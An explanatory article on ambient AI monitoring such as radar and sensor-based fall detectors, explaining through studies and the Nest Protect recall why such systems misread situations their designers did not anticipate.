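# Why unobtrusive ambient AI fails in situations its designers did not anticipate

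## What is ambient AI, and how does it decide what is going on?

Ambient AI is software that continuously senses a place, infers what the people there are doing or need, and acts or raises an alert without being asked. Its sensors are installed in the building, for example on a ceiling, in a door frame or under a mattress. One such system might phone a carer when someone falls in their bedroom, and another might alert hospital nurses when a confused patient climbs out of bed. Most designers also want the system to be unobtrusive, meaning that it demands no attention in ordinary use, so people in the room have nothing to wear, press or confirm.

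In *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991), Mark Weiser of Xerox's research center in Palo Alto imagined hundreds of small computers in every room, so ordinary that people would stop noticing them. He called this ubiquitous computing. The experimental rooms he described could already greet people by name and forward their phone calls because everyone wore a clip-on badge that broadcast the wearer's identity. "No revolution in artificial intelligence is needed," he wrote. Without badges, software has to infer from indirect signals who is there and what they are doing. Systems now do this with a perception model, the learned component that turns sensor signals into a label such as "asleep" or "fall".

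The phrase "ambient intelligence" came from the electronics company Philips seven years later. Gunnarsdóttir and Arribas-Ayllon, in *The AMI innovation narrative*, trace it to a presentation that Zelkha and Epstein gave there in June 1998. A draft speech from the same month, *Script for Digital Living Room Conference Keynote* (1998), predicts that technology will move from explicit instruction to anticipation. It compares household needs with bodily ones, such as circulating blood, which nobody thinks about, and walking, which hardly anybody thinks about except on ice. It argues that people should have to attend to a need only when it is "unanticipated, unpredictable". That is a sensible division of labour, but it depends on somebody or something noticing when such a need arises.

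European research policy took the idea up quickly. An advisory group to the European Commission commissioned *Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010* (Ducatel, Bogdanowicz and colleagues, 2001), which described surroundings that recognise individuals and respond to them "in a seamless, unobtrusive and often invisible way". The experts involved also wanted an off switch within reach, safety testing, and protection against deliberate misuse. The Commission's research news service, CORDIS, put the budget of the related research programme at 3.6 billion euros in *Scenarios for the future set to stimulate interest in FP6*. Gunnarsdóttir and Arribas-Ayllon judge that the promised intelligence largely failed to arrive. Their account covers roughly the first decade, before today's neural networks for video and radar, so their judgement does not extend to current systems.

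### Why people want a system that asks for nothing

The case for unobtrusive devices in the 1998 speech is comfort, since every demand a device makes on someone's attention in a living room lowers its value. A more serious reason is that some people who needed help had a button that would bring it and did not press it.

Fleming and Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, followed 110 people aged over 90, most of them in the English city of Cambridge, for a year. Sixty-six of them fell, a total of 265 times. In 143 of those falls, the person was alone and could not get up. A call alarm, either a pendant or a bell in the room, was available in 141 of these falls, but in 113 (80%) the person did not use it to get help. Thirty-eight of these falls left someone on the floor for more than an hour, and the alarm went unused in 37 of them. Of the 28 falls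 in which the person used the alarm, only one or perhaps two led to a wait that long.

An hour on the floor matters. *The Biomechanics of Healthy Older Adults Rising from the Floor Independently*, a 2023 study, cites evidence that people who lie there longer than that are more likely to die within six months, even if the fall did not injure them. (Frailer people also lie there longer, so the floor need not be the whole cause.)

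The reasons for not pressing the button varied. One participant kept the pendant on the back of a chair. Another had put it on the bedside table before undressing, fell out of reach of it, and lay there until morning. One pendant failed after a power cut. Severe cognitive impairment raised the odds of a long wait about eightfold, although the estimate is imprecise with so few people (95% interval 2.1 to 31). Fleming and Brayne suggest that detectors that need no action from the wearer could help this group in particular.

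Their study is good evidence of a need, but it covered only very old people in one cohort and did not test any automatic detector. Enthusiasts for automatic detection also tend to overlook that some participants chose not to use their alarms. One woman was wearing hers but did not use it "for fear of being taken into hospital". Another participant wanted to get up unaided and eventually did. A system that calls for help automatically can help someone who cannot reach the button, but it would also call when someone has chosen not to.

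### From a signal to a phone call

Suppose a woman of 92 gets up at three in the morning, takes hold of her walking frame and falls beside the bed. This is an ordinary way to fall. *Fall incidents unraveled*, a 2013 analysis of 26 real falls filmed among three frail older people, found that most happened while the person was walking or changing position, and more than half while the person was using a walking aid. Five steps lead from her fall to an alert on the carer's phone.

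1. **Sensor.** A radar unit on the wall sends out radio waves and picks up the echoes. Movement towards the unit raises the frequency of an echo and movement away lowers it, so the raw signal is a stream of distances and speeds. Nothing in it is yet a woman or a fall.
2. **Perception model.** Software turns the stream into something like a picture, often a plot of speed against time, and feeds it to a model that has learned from labelled examples. *Human Activity Recognition using Ceiling-Mounted Multi-Radar Sensors* (2026) lists such plots among the usual inputs and convolutional neural networks, a type first popular for images, among the usual models. The network gives each label on a fixed list a score: say 0.71 for "fall", 0.22 for "sitting down" and the rest for everything else.
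3. **Inferred situation.** A label covering a few seconds is not enough to act on. The software combines it with other facts: the mattress sensor registers no weight, the door has stayed shut, and a minute has gone by without movement. Together these give "resident on the floor, alone, not getting up".
4. **Rule or planner.** A rule might read: if the fall score exceeds 0.6 and nobody stands up within 60 seconds, call the carer. A planner chooses among several responses, for instance asking the woman through a loudspeaker whether she is all right.
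5. **Action.** The phone rings.

The scores and thresholds here are invented, but the order of the steps is standard. *Ambient intelligence* (Cook, Augusto and Jakkula, 2009) summarizes them as sensing, reasoning and acting. Some home systems in 2026 use a vision-language model, a large model that describes images in words, for the middle step. Its description of a camera picture then triggers the rule.

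Each step passes on less information than it received, so by the time the rule runs, only a few labels and timings remain from the original echoes. If the woman had slid slowly off the edge of the mattress and the network had labelled that "sitting down", the rule's condition would not have been met and the system would have made no call, even with every component working. The next day, an engineer reading the log would see only that a resident had sat down at three in the morning.

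### What each sensor can and cannot register

No later step can recover what the sensor failed to pick up, so the choice of sensor limits everything after it.

**Motion detectors and door contacts** are the cheapest and most discreet option. A door contact registers that a door has opened or closed. A motion detector registers movement but, as Cook and colleagues point out, not who or what moved. It also can't distinguish a woman asleep in bed from a woman lying still on the floor, since neither is moving. A pressure sensor under the mattress helps a little. According to *Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice*, it can distinguish lying from sitting in bed. It can also register that she has left the bed, but not what happens to her afterwards.

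**Microphones** can pick up a thud or a cry, even in the dark, but they also pick up the television. *A Comparative Overview of Technological Advances in Fall Detection Systems* rates sound as unreliable on its own and prone to false alarms, and *Radar-Based Fall Detection Using Micro-Doppler Signatures* names background noise as its main weakness. A soft fall by someone who does not call out may produce no usable sound.

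**Cameras** capture more than other sensors, including posture, objects, faces and whether a second person is in the room. But *The Radar-based Activities of Daily Living (R-ADL) Dataset* (2026) notes that ordinary cameras fail in low light and that obstructions block infrared ones. A bedroom at night is therefore close to the worst case for an ordinary camera, and few people would want one there.

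**Radar** seems to solve both problems. *Non-Contact Fall Detection System Using 4D Imaging Radar for Elderly Safety* explains that it works in darkness and through furniture and even walls, without producing a picture that identifies anyone. But *OrganicHAR* (2026), which compares several privacy-preserving sensors, points out that Doppler radar captures only motion along the line between sensor and body, and that it has trouble with height. A fall detector needs height to tell whether someone is lying on the bed or on the floor next to it. Installers can put the radar on the ceiling, where a fall runs along the line of sight, but then a person walking across the room gives a weaker signal.

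**Wi-Fi signals** need the least new equipment. A moving body disturbs radio waves that already cross the room, and software can learn the pattern of the disturbance. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) surveys research that includes attempts to recognise activities through a wall with off-the-shelf Wi-Fi devices. Radar usually needs dedicated hardware and careful calibration, according to *Exploring the Feasibility of Fall Detection Using Bluetooth Low Energy Channel Sounding*. Radio methods detect little except movement. *PoHAR* (2026) gives the example of a system without a camera, which can detect that someone is stir-frying but not what is in the pan.

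The sensors people mind least tend to collect the least information. The thermal sensor in *OrganicHAR* produces a 10 by 10 grid of temperature readings, while a high-definition camera frame has about two million pixels. The grid is too coarse to show a recognisable face, which is its appeal, but a warm patch near the floor could be a woman, a large dog or a heater. There are exceptions, such as radar, which works better than an ordinary camera in a dark room. Designers can also combine several weak sensors so that one detects what another misses. *Exploring the Feasibility of Fall Detection Using Bluetooth Low Energy Channel Sounding* reports that such hybrids are often the most sensitive and robust. They also take more work to install, synchronise and maintain, which is a drawback in a product meant for someone living alone.

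### Changed settings, rare events and deceptions

Designers tune the whole chain on the situations they had in mind. Real situations can differ from those in three ways, which call for different remedies.

If a family replaces the bed with a hospital bed or moves the wardrobe in front of the radar, the woman being monitored produces new signals even though she behaves as she always has. Machine-learning researchers use the term "distribution shift" for such a gap between the situations a system was trained on and those in which it is used. Retraining the system on new recordings from the room may restore much of the lost accuracy.

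The room can also stay the same while a very rare event happens in it, such as a slow slide to the floor, a seizure, or a fall that takes a visitor down too. New recordings help little, because a month of them will probably contain no such event.

A person can also arrange a sound, an object or a scene so that the system misreads it, which researchers call an adversarial input. Someone trying to fool a detector can look for errors that remain after the last repair, which makes this different from an accidental change such as moved furniture. The two can overlap, since an intruder may choose a week when the cameras have just been moved.

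### Counting the errors

A detector can go wrong in two directions. A false alarm is an alert with no event behind it, and a miss is an event with no alert. *Reduction of Vision-Based Models for Fall Detection*, published in 2024, cites a detector built from infrared and microwave motion sensing plus pressure mats, with an accuracy of 89.33%, a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 77.14%. The smallest whole numbers that fit those three percentages are 40 falls and 35 other events, which would have come out like this:

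| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Fall** | 40 | 0 (misses) |
| **No fall** | 8 (false alarms) | 27 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the detector got right, here 67 of 75. Sensitivity is the share of real events that it detected, here 40 of 40. Specificity is the share of non-events that it correctly left unflagged, here 27 of 35. Sensitivity alone is close to meaningless, because a detector that always raises an alarm has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

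The person who answers the phone cares about precision, the share of alerts that correspond to real falls. Precision in the table is 83% (40 of 48 alerts), but more than half of the events in the table are falls. In an actual bedroom, nearly everything that happens is something else, such as sitting down, making the bed or dropping a book. If the detector still flags 8 out of every 35 such events, most of its alerts will be false, even though its sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

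## Why does a system that passed its tests misread an unusual situation?

In November 2013, the Californian company Nest Labs began selling Nest Protect, a smoke and carbon monoxide alarm that people could silence by waving at it. Burnt toast often sets off smoke alarms, and people usually climb on a chair to silence them. According to Fortune (2013), the new alarm's ultrasonic and activity sensors detected a hand waved within six to eight feet. Nest named the feature Nest Wave and shipped every alarm with it switched on.

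Less than five months later, Nest stopped selling the alarm after its own laboratory tests showed that the software could mistake other movements for a wave. "If this occurs during a fire, this could delay the alarm going off," the company said in a statement printed in Gizmodo's *Nest Halts Sale of Protect Over Safety Concerns*. On May 21, 2014, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced a recall of about 440,000 alarms in *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke CO Alarms*. The repair was a software update that disabled Nest Wave, and it reached only alarms connected to the internet. Nest had received no reports of incidents, injuries or damage.

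In a letter that appears in Business Insider's *Nest Has Halted Sales Of Its Smoke Detector*, Nest's chief executive, Tony Fadell, told customers that the tests had turned up a "unique combination of circumstances". He did not say what the circumstances were, but they could include people near a fire fanning the smoke with a towel, running past the alarm or reaching for a child. These people would be moving because the smoke is dangerous, whereas Nest had designed for someone waving an arm because it is harmless.

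A system can misread a situation even when none of its parts malfunction. The sensors can register a real movement, the software can match it to the pattern of a wave, and the alarm can go quiet as its designers intended. Errors like this have several causes.

### The home is not the test set

Developers usually test a perception model on recordings held back from training. These often come from the same people, rooms and sensors as the training data, so a high score means that the model does well under similar conditions. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), which concerns phones rather than rooms, warns that such tests frequently hide the performance losses that appear with new users or new datasets. Earlier studies put these losses at up to about 40%.

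The mathematical description of the problem is short. Write x for the signal that reaches the model and y for what is actually going on. The training data have a joint distribution P(x, y), which gives how often each signal occurs together with each situation. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012), Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues define distribution shift, which they call dataset shift, as any difference between this joint distribution in training and the one in use. The distribution can be factored in two ways:

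P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

The change can therefore lie in how often the signals occur, in how often the situations occur, or in what a given signal means.

Suppose the developers recorded people who walk briskly, but the resident shuffles. Most of the radar traces are now slow, and the model misreads them because it had few slow examples to learn from. An expert would still label them "walking". Researchers call this covariate shift, a change in the distribution of inputs, P(x), that leaves their correct labels the same. Training on recordings of slower walkers should largely fix the problem.

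**A change in P(y).** Suppose a new blood pressure drug makes the resident dizzy, and she falls once a month instead of once in three years. Each fall produces the same kind of signal as before, so P(x | y) is unchanged, but falls are now 36 times as common. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this prior probability shift. A model trained at the old rate will keep classifying ambiguous signals as something harmless.

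Anyone who knows the new rate of falls can correct the system's probabilities without retraining it. They multiply each outcome's probability by the ratio of its new rate to its old one, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. Because she now falls 36 times as often, a signal that used to carry a 2% chance of a fall now carries about 42% (0.02 × 36 = 0.72, against 0.98 for everything else).

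**A change in P(y | x).** A family puts a sensor on their mother's kettle. She switches it on at seven every morning, so the signal means she is up and well. Then a home help starts coming in at seven and makes the tea while the mother stays in bed. The log looks the same as before, but it no longer shows whether she is up and well. This is concept shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues consider the hardest of the three kinds of shift to deal with.

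The household versions are slightly looser than the formal definitions. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve the term covariate shift for problems in which the signal causes the label, as when a pattern of card payments determines whether there has been fraud. In a bedroom the causation runs the other way, because a fall causes the radar echo. By their definitions, moving a wardrobe in front of the radar changes P(x | y) and so counts as concept shift, although many engineers would call it covariate shift. Under either name, the practical question is whether the same signal still indicates the same event.

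Signals alone often can't show what has changed, so somebody has to go and look. The kettle log is the extreme case because nothing in it changes. Even a visible change can have more than one explanation. If slow traces become more common, the resident may be walking more slowly, or she may be sliding to the floor more often. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) makes the general point that, under its assumptions, the data alone cannot distinguish covariate shift from prior probability shift.

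The change may also come from the system rather than the resident. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) separate changes in the population from faults in the pipeline that prepares the data. In a home, such a fault would be a sensor clock that has slipped by six hours, so that breakfast appears to happen at night. In their experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two sources generally gave better estimates of how well the model was performing and how much a repair would help. They also point out that detecting a shift does not reveal how it affects the model. The size of the change in the signals is not a reliable guide to how much it matters.

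In each of these examples, only one thing changes. Moreno-Torres and colleagues also list cases in which both factors change at once, but they set them aside as rarer and, at the time, impossible to solve. Such cases seem less rare in home monitoring. When an old woman moves into a care home, the room, her routine, her risk of falling and the number of people around her all change in the same week. *DomusFM* (2026) notes that residents' behaviour may vary substantially from home to home and over time, and that labelled recordings from real homes are hard to collect. A supplier is unlikely to have recordings of this woman in her new room until she has moved in.

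### One silence, two explanations

Better training data would help with most of the problems so far. They do not help when two situations produce the same signal.

Take a motion detector in a living room. On one day in three, the resident naps in the afternoon and the detector registers nothing for an hour. On one day in 3,000, she collapses and the detector registers nothing for an hour. (Both rates are invented, but not absurd for someone living alone.) In 3,000 days there will be about 1,000 naps and one collapse. If the two silences are identical, the chance that any one of them is a collapse is

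P(collapse | silence) = (1/3,000) / (1/3,000 + 1/3) = 1/1,001

or about 0.1%. A model tuned for accuracy answers "nap" every time. It is right about 1,000 of the 1,001 silences, an accuracy of 99.9%, and it misses every collapse.

The model in this example has the probabilities right. More recordings would only confirm that 1 in 1,001 is correct, and a larger neural network would produce the same figure. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Based Pervasive Systems* (Balditsyn, Lalanda et al., 2025) distinguishes uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce, from uncertainty inherent in the data, which it can't. The uncertainty about the silent hour is inherent as long as the motion detector is the only source of data.

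Designers can change the system's goal. A system should act on a 1-in-1,001 chance of a collapse if missing one is more than 1,000 times as bad as checking on someone who is asleep. Many families would say that it is, though being woken a few hundred times might change their minds. Designers who aim for accuracy settle this question without noticing, because accuracy counts a missed collapse and a needless check as equally bad.

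Designers can also make the system wait longer before it responds to silence. Suppose that only one nap in 500 lasts longer than four hours, while a woman who has collapsed stays silent until someone finds her. After four hours, only two of the 1,000 naps are still going, alongside the one collapse, so the chance of a collapse has risen from 1 in 1,001 to 1 in 3. But by then she has been on the floor for four hours. The evidence suggests that more than one hour there may harm her, so waiting is a poor way to become more certain.

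A third option is to add context. *TRACE* (Shi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives a mild example of the ambiguity, in which sensors place someone at the dining table and the software labels her as eating when she is reading. The system, also called TRACE, gives a large language model the first guesses of ordinary recognition software, along with the time of day, recent activities and the person's routines. The language model then revises any guess that seems implausible. Shi and colleagues report better accuracy on complex activities in public benchmarks, and more stable timelines.

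That design is sensible for everyday activities, but it would cause problems if used to catch emergencies, because it corrects interpretations towards what usually happens. One of its aims is to suppress detections that do not fit the context, and a collapse does not fit. If the resident naps most afternoons, her routine makes "nap" even more plausible on the afternoon when she has collapsed.

*TRACE* sets a person's location to "out of home" if the last event came from a sensor at the entrance and no other sensor responds for three minutes. This is usually correct, but a woman who takes in a parcel, shuts the front door and collapses on the doormat could leave exactly the same record. Shi and colleagues built the system to recognise daily activities, not to raise alarms, so the rule is reasonable where they use it. However, a monitoring service that reused the rule could treat her flat as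 empty.

### When the right label is not on the list

An hour of silence could fit at least two labels, and sometimes none of them is right. Most perception models assign labels from a fixed list, which researchers call a closed label set. If the list contains only "fall", "sitting down" and "walking", the model will label a resident's seizure in her armchair as one of those three.

The last step of the usual network makes this unavoidable. For each label the network computes a raw score z, which can be any number, and a function called softmax converts the raw scores into something that looks like probabilities:

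score for label i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_n))

The system converts its raw scores for the three labels into percentages that are always positive and add up to 100%, whatever the sensor picked up. For example, raw scores of 2, 0.5 and −1 become 78.6%, 17.5% and 3.9%.

Subtracting five from each raw score gives −3, −4.5 and −6. The converted scores are again 78.6%, 17.5% and 3.9%, because softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores. Loosely speaking, the first set might come from a signal that strongly resembles a fall, and the second from a signal that resembles nothing on the list but is slightly closer to a fall than to the rest. A rule that fires when the converted fall score exceeds 60% fires in both cases. Balditsyn and colleagues note that softmax scores often overstate confidence, both for wrong answers and for data unlike the training set. Methods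 for detecting unfamiliar inputs have their own problems, but the softmax percentage is a bad substitute for them.

Adding a label called "other" helps with the activities that developers thought to record under it. But the model learns "other" from examples, just as it learns "fall". If those examples show people vacuuming and playing with a dog, the model may label a seizure "exercising" because it looks more like exercise than like either of those activities. Balditsyn and colleagues also observe that people take up new activities over time. A list of labels that covered everything people did in the house last year may therefore be incomplete this year.

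The system's rules work from labels, so nobody can have written a rule for a seizure if there is no label for one. The best outcome is then that the system happens to assign a wrong label that triggers a call. Some fall detectors probably do catch seizures this way, when the person ends up on the floor.

### Models with the same score that behave differently

A laboratory might record 500 falls, with volunteers landing on a crash mat to avoid injury, and put the mat away for its other recordings. A model trained on these recordings could then identify a fall either by a body that drops and stays low or by the mat on the floor. The falls held back for testing also include the mat, so the test score can't show which rule the model learned. If it learned to rely on the mat, it will miss every fall in a bedroom without one, where a model that relies on the body would still work.

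Machine-learning researchers call a cue like the mat a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in the available data but has no stable connection with the event. If some of the volunteers fell slowly and their falls are hard to detect, the mat predicts falls better than the body does, and training will favour it. If the two predict falls equally well, the data don't determine which one the model learns to use, and the choice may be random.

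In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-back data. Chance can then determine which model it returns. To measure the effect of chance, they trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary details such as the network's starting values.

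On the ordinary test the models scored 75.9%, give or take 0.11 percentage points, so they seemed equally good. On pixelated pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, roughly 20 times the earlier spread. The drop in the average is ordinary distribution shift, but the wider spread is a separate problem, because it means that models that scored almost the same on the test had learned different things. D'Amour and colleagues found a similar divergence in models that detect eye disease from retinal photographs when the photographs came from a type of camera missing from the training data.

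These results come from photographs, and the spread among radar-based fall detectors could be smaller or larger. But the same problem can arise whenever a flexible model is tested on data that resembles its training data, as fall detectors commonly are. The retinal result seems the closer parallel, because a supplier creates much the same situation by replacing a discontinued sensor with a newer one.

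Underspecification also makes it harder to compare products. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), a paper on medical imaging, argues that showing one model beats another takes stronger evidence than usual once you account for the variation between seeds. A buyer choosing between detectors that score 96% and 97% on similar tests learns very little from those scores about which would do better in a particular ward. Similarly, a retrained model that matches the old one on the supplier's test may still behave differently in a room where the old one had worked for years.

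### Can anyone list the context in advance?

Much of this looks like a shortage of information. The software could have drawn a better conclusion if its data had included the fire, the home help who made the tea or the resident's seizure disorder. The remedy would seem to be to list everything that matters and give the system all of it.

Some smart-home designers have tried to write down the relevant knowledge as rules. *A Survey of Human Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* (Bouchabou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) reports that this method requires complete knowledge of the domain and adapts poorly to new settings, and that a new rule can break or bypass the old ones. Models that learn from data avoid some of these problems, but they need many examples of whatever they are to recognise.

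Part of the difficulty is the number of possible situations. Consider 20 yes-or-no facts about a household, such as whether it is dark, whether the television is on, whether there is a visitor, a dog, a walking frame or a fan heater, and whether the resident has been drinking. These facts can combine in 2^20 = 1,048,576 ways. A team working around the clock and staging each combination for one minute would need just under two years, and adding one more fact would double that time.

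The figure of a million combinations exaggerates the problem. Many of them never occur, and most of the rest make no difference. If each fact affected the system separately, 21 trials would be enough, one as a baseline and one for each fact switched on alone. The other combinations matter only to the extent that facts interact, as they sometimes do. The Nest alarm could handle smoke alone, or a person moving about underneath it, but the two together were hazardous.

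A more radical objection is that no such list can be completed, however long the designers work on it. It goes back to Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who worked at the same Xerox research center as Weiser. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she analysed films of people trying to use a photocopier with a built-in help system. The system compared what users did with a plan of what they should be doing at that stage. It could register only actions that changed the state of the machine, such as pressing a button or closing a cover, and not the users' conversation or puzzled looks. Sometimes users misunderstood the task but happened to do something that fitted the plan, so the machine moved on to its next instruction and the mistake surfaced only later.

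Suchman concluded that people use a plan as a rough guide and work out the details as situations arise, rather than following it the way a computer runs a program. If she is right, a designer cannot deduce what someone is doing from a plan and a few sensor events, because the person is improvising and the same events fit several courses of action.

Saul Greenberg, a computer scientist, made a similar argument about context-aware software in *Context as a Dynamic Construct* (2001). He accepted that some situations are stable and predictable, but argued that for many others a designer may be unable to say in advance which situations can arise, what information would identify them, or what the right response would be. A designer who listed every situation would still need sensors that could tell them apart, and even with perfect sensors would still need to know whether the woman on the floor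 wants help.

Paul Dourish went further in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context* (2004), arguing that the activity itself determines which facts count as context. Software engineers, he wrote, tend to treat context as a stable set of facts that can be described separately from the activity it surrounds. Suppose a physiotherapist has told the resident to do stretches on the bedroom floor. Lying there for ten minutes is now exercise, but no measurement of the room has changed, and "has been given floor exercises" was probably not among anyone's 20 facts.

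Suchman's evidence is a close study of a few people and one photocopier, and Greenberg and Dourish offer reasoning and examples, not error rates. All three were also writing before neural networks became the main method of machine perception. A network can pick up on cues that no designer listed, so failing to list a factor no longer guarantees an error. But the network still depends on what its training data include. If no one in the recordings did physiotherapy on the floor, the network has much the same gap as a rule-based system whose engineer forgot to write a rule for it.

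Anind Dey's *Understanding and Using Context* (2001) offers a practical reply, which is that designers need to describe only the part of the world that bears on the system's task. Dey counts information as context only if it characterises the situation of someone or something relevant to the interaction between a user and an application. This makes the list of things to describe much shorter. In his example of an electronic guide for an indoor tour, the presence of companions is context because the visitor may want to see what they are seeing, but the weather is not, because it makes no difference to the guide.

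The reply works well for a light that comes on when somebody enters a corridor. The sensor measures nearly what the system responds to, few other facts matter, and an error wastes only a little electricity. The reply works less well as soon as the system has to infer what someone intends or needs. The seemingly narrow task of calling for help when the resident has fallen and can't get up depends on facts that a radar doesn't measure: whether she is exercising, whether she wants help, and whether the person on the floor is even the resident.

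Designers often shorten the list by assuming some of the facts. They commonly assume that the resident lives alone. *Multi-Resident Data Association in Smart Homes via MDP Modeling and Behavior Cloning* (2026) describes a review of 46 studies of health monitoring in smart homes, only a small minority of which reported accuracy for more than one person. None of the clinical studies with ambient sensors had specifically validated its system in a realistic shared home. The assumption is harmless while a widow has no visitors. But when her sister comes to stay for a week, movement in the kitchen no longer shows that the widow is all right, because it could be her sister moving.

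Nest's alarm needs almost no context to sound when there is smoke, because a false alarm over burnt toast is only annoying. But to go quiet when somebody waves, the software has to work out what a movement means, which depends on who is moving and why. Nest fixed the problem by removing the wave feature. About two months after the halt in sales, Green Building Advisor reported that the alarm was back in the shops and 30 dollars cheaper.

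## How much accuracy is lost outside the laboratory?

Nest withdrew its smoke alarm over one fault that its own engineers had found, so the recall doesn't show how much worse an ordinary detector performs outside the laboratory. Researchers have measured that loss for two tasks, detecting falls and recognising everyday activities. Most of the fall studies used sensors worn on the body, so they are an imperfect guide to sensors on a wall, but they include a direct comparison of the same algorithms on staged and real falls.

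### Staged falls and real ones

Real falls are hard to record. Bagalà, Becker and colleagues (2012) estimated in *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* that capturing 100 of them would take about 100,000 days of recording. Most developers therefore ask healthy volunteers to fall onto something soft.

Bagalà and colleagues ran 13 published algorithms on recordings of 29 real falls. Almost all the falls came from nine patients with progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare brain disease that impairs balance. The patients were 66 years old on average and wore an accelerometer, which measures changes in speed, on a belt at the lower back.

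Most of these algorithms are short lists of rules. An accelerometer at rest reads 1 g, the pull of gravity. The reading drops while the wearer is falling and jumps when they hit the floor. One algorithm raises an alarm only if the reading drops below 0.6 g, a strong impact follows within a second, and the sensor's angle two seconds after the impact is consistent with the wearer lying down.

*Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology* (Broadley, Klenk and colleagues, 2018) compares the algorithms' old results on staged falls with their new results on real ones. On staged falls, their average sensitivity was 91% and their average specificity was 99%. On real falls, the averages were 57% and 83%, so the share of falls that the algorithms missed rose from 9% to 43%.

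The typical algorithm lost more sensitivity than specificity. Two of the 13 algorithms pulled the average specificity down. Bagalà and colleagues followed the designers' advice and set the thresholds for these two low enough to catch every fall in the collection. As a result, the two classified most ordinary movement as falls, with specificities of 19% and 12%. Ten of the other 11 stayed above 94%.

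The algorithm with the best balance of sensitivity and specificity had scored 100% on both with staged falls. With real falls, it detected 24 of 29 and raised 39 false alarms in 1,170 minutes of activity, for a sensitivity of 83%, a specificity of 97% and a precision of 38%. The researchers had divided a week of recordings into 10,050 one-minute pieces and discarded those with too little movement to trigger any of the algorithms. If they had kept those pieces, the specificity would have risen to 99.6% with the same 39 false alarms.

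Most of the missed falls did not fit the expected pattern of a hard impact and then lying flat. Someone who lands on a bed or sofa, or slides down a wall, may not hit anything hard enough to meet the impact rule. Patients who fell on their knees or buttocks, or against a table or walking frame, did not end up lying flat, so the posture rule missed them. Adding rules generally meant that more falls were missed, because a fall had to satisfy all of them. Broadley and colleagues point out that a volunteer expects to fall and knows it won't hurt, which probably suppresses the reflexes people use to save themselves.

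The algorithms were simple and the patients unusual, so the exact figures may not apply to other old people or other software. Trials of complete devices suggest that the problem is more general. *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning* (Palmerini, Klenk and colleagues, 2020) cites tests of a wearable detector. Its manufacturer reported that it detected about 94% of falls staged by 59 people, but when 18 people wore it in daily life, it detected 25% of their falls.

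Aziz, Klenk and colleagues (2017), in *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system*, give the counts for an experimental Philips pendant that nursing-home residents wore for six months. The residents fell 89 times, and the pendant detected 17 of those falls, missing about four in five. It also raised 111 false alarms, so only 13% of its alerts were real. Even so, false alarms were infrequent. According to Broadley and colleagues, the trial covered 9,300 days of monitoring, which works out at one false alarm every 84 days per resident. Some of the 111 may have been real falls that staff never reported, since the researchers used staff reports to decide what counted as a fall.

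Staged falls can still be useful for training. Aziz and colleagues trained a detector entirely on staged falls by ten young adults, but they chose the seven kinds of fall most common among older people in long-term care. They also had the volunteers act out five kinds of near-fall and eight everyday activities. In recordings from older people, the detector caught 8 of 10 real falls, with between 0.05 and 0.15 false alarms an hour, which is much better than most of the 13 earlier algorithms. With only ten falls, though, the result is consistent with a true sensitivity anywhere from 44% to 97%, and both misses came from the same patient. The researchers credit the more realistic staging and the switch from fixed rules to machine learning, but their experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

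### Training on real falls

Palmerini and colleagues used only real falls. Their data consisted of 143 falls by 40 people from FARSEEING, a European collection of fall recordings, and 180 hours of everyday movement from 15 people. The participants had a moderate to high risk of falling, some because of Parkinson's disease or a related condition, and again wore the sensor on the lower back.

The software looked for any jolt above 1.4 g and took five measurements around it, including the lowest reading just before the jolt, the height of the peak, and how still the person was over the next 25 seconds or so. A classifier then decided whether the event was a fall. The researchers always tested it on people whose data had not been used to train it, which removes one common source of inflated scores.

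The most promising version detected 81.1% of the falls and raised 0.56 false alarms an hour, or about one every two hours. Palmerini and colleagues consider the sensitivity acceptable for real use and the false alarms far too frequent. Changing the score at which the software raises an alarm trades one kind of error for the other:

| Falls detected | False alarms per hour | False alarms in a 12-hour day |
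|---|---|---|
| 53.8% | 0.06 | 0.7 |
| 64.3% | 0.11 | 1.3 |
| 81.1% | 0.56 | 6.7 |
| 93.7% | 2.78 | 33 |
| 95.1% | 5.56 | 67 |

The fourth row has 18 more detected falls than the third, out of 143, and five times as many false alarms. Only the first row, if any, describes a product that many people would keep switched on, and that product misses nearly half the falls.

The false-alarm rates may be somewhat too high. The researchers counted every misclassified jolt as a separate alarm, so a minute of vigorous vacuuming could count several times, whereas the detector that Aziz and colleagues built paused for 30 seconds after each alarm. The 53.7% precision is also too high, which makes the detector look better than it is, because it was calculated from 143 falls and 180 hours of ordinary life, as if somebody fell almost every hour.

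Palmerini and colleagues also retested an older rule-based algorithm, which did much worse on their recordings than in its designers' trial, although both tests used real falls. The designers reported that it detected 80% of the falls and raised 0.049 false alarms an hour. On the new recordings it detected 30% and raised 0.82 false alarms an hour, about 17 times as many. The designers' trial took place in care units for elderly people and recorded only 15 falls, so luck and differences between the two groups of people may explain part of the gap.

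### Falls recorded by cameras and radar

A sensor on the wall avoids some of these problems. Nobody has to remember to wear it, and a camera or radar can detect where a person ends up as well as how hard they landed. But it covers only part of the home, and furniture can get in the way. The accuracy losses measured with belts and pendants therefore may not match those of ambient systems.

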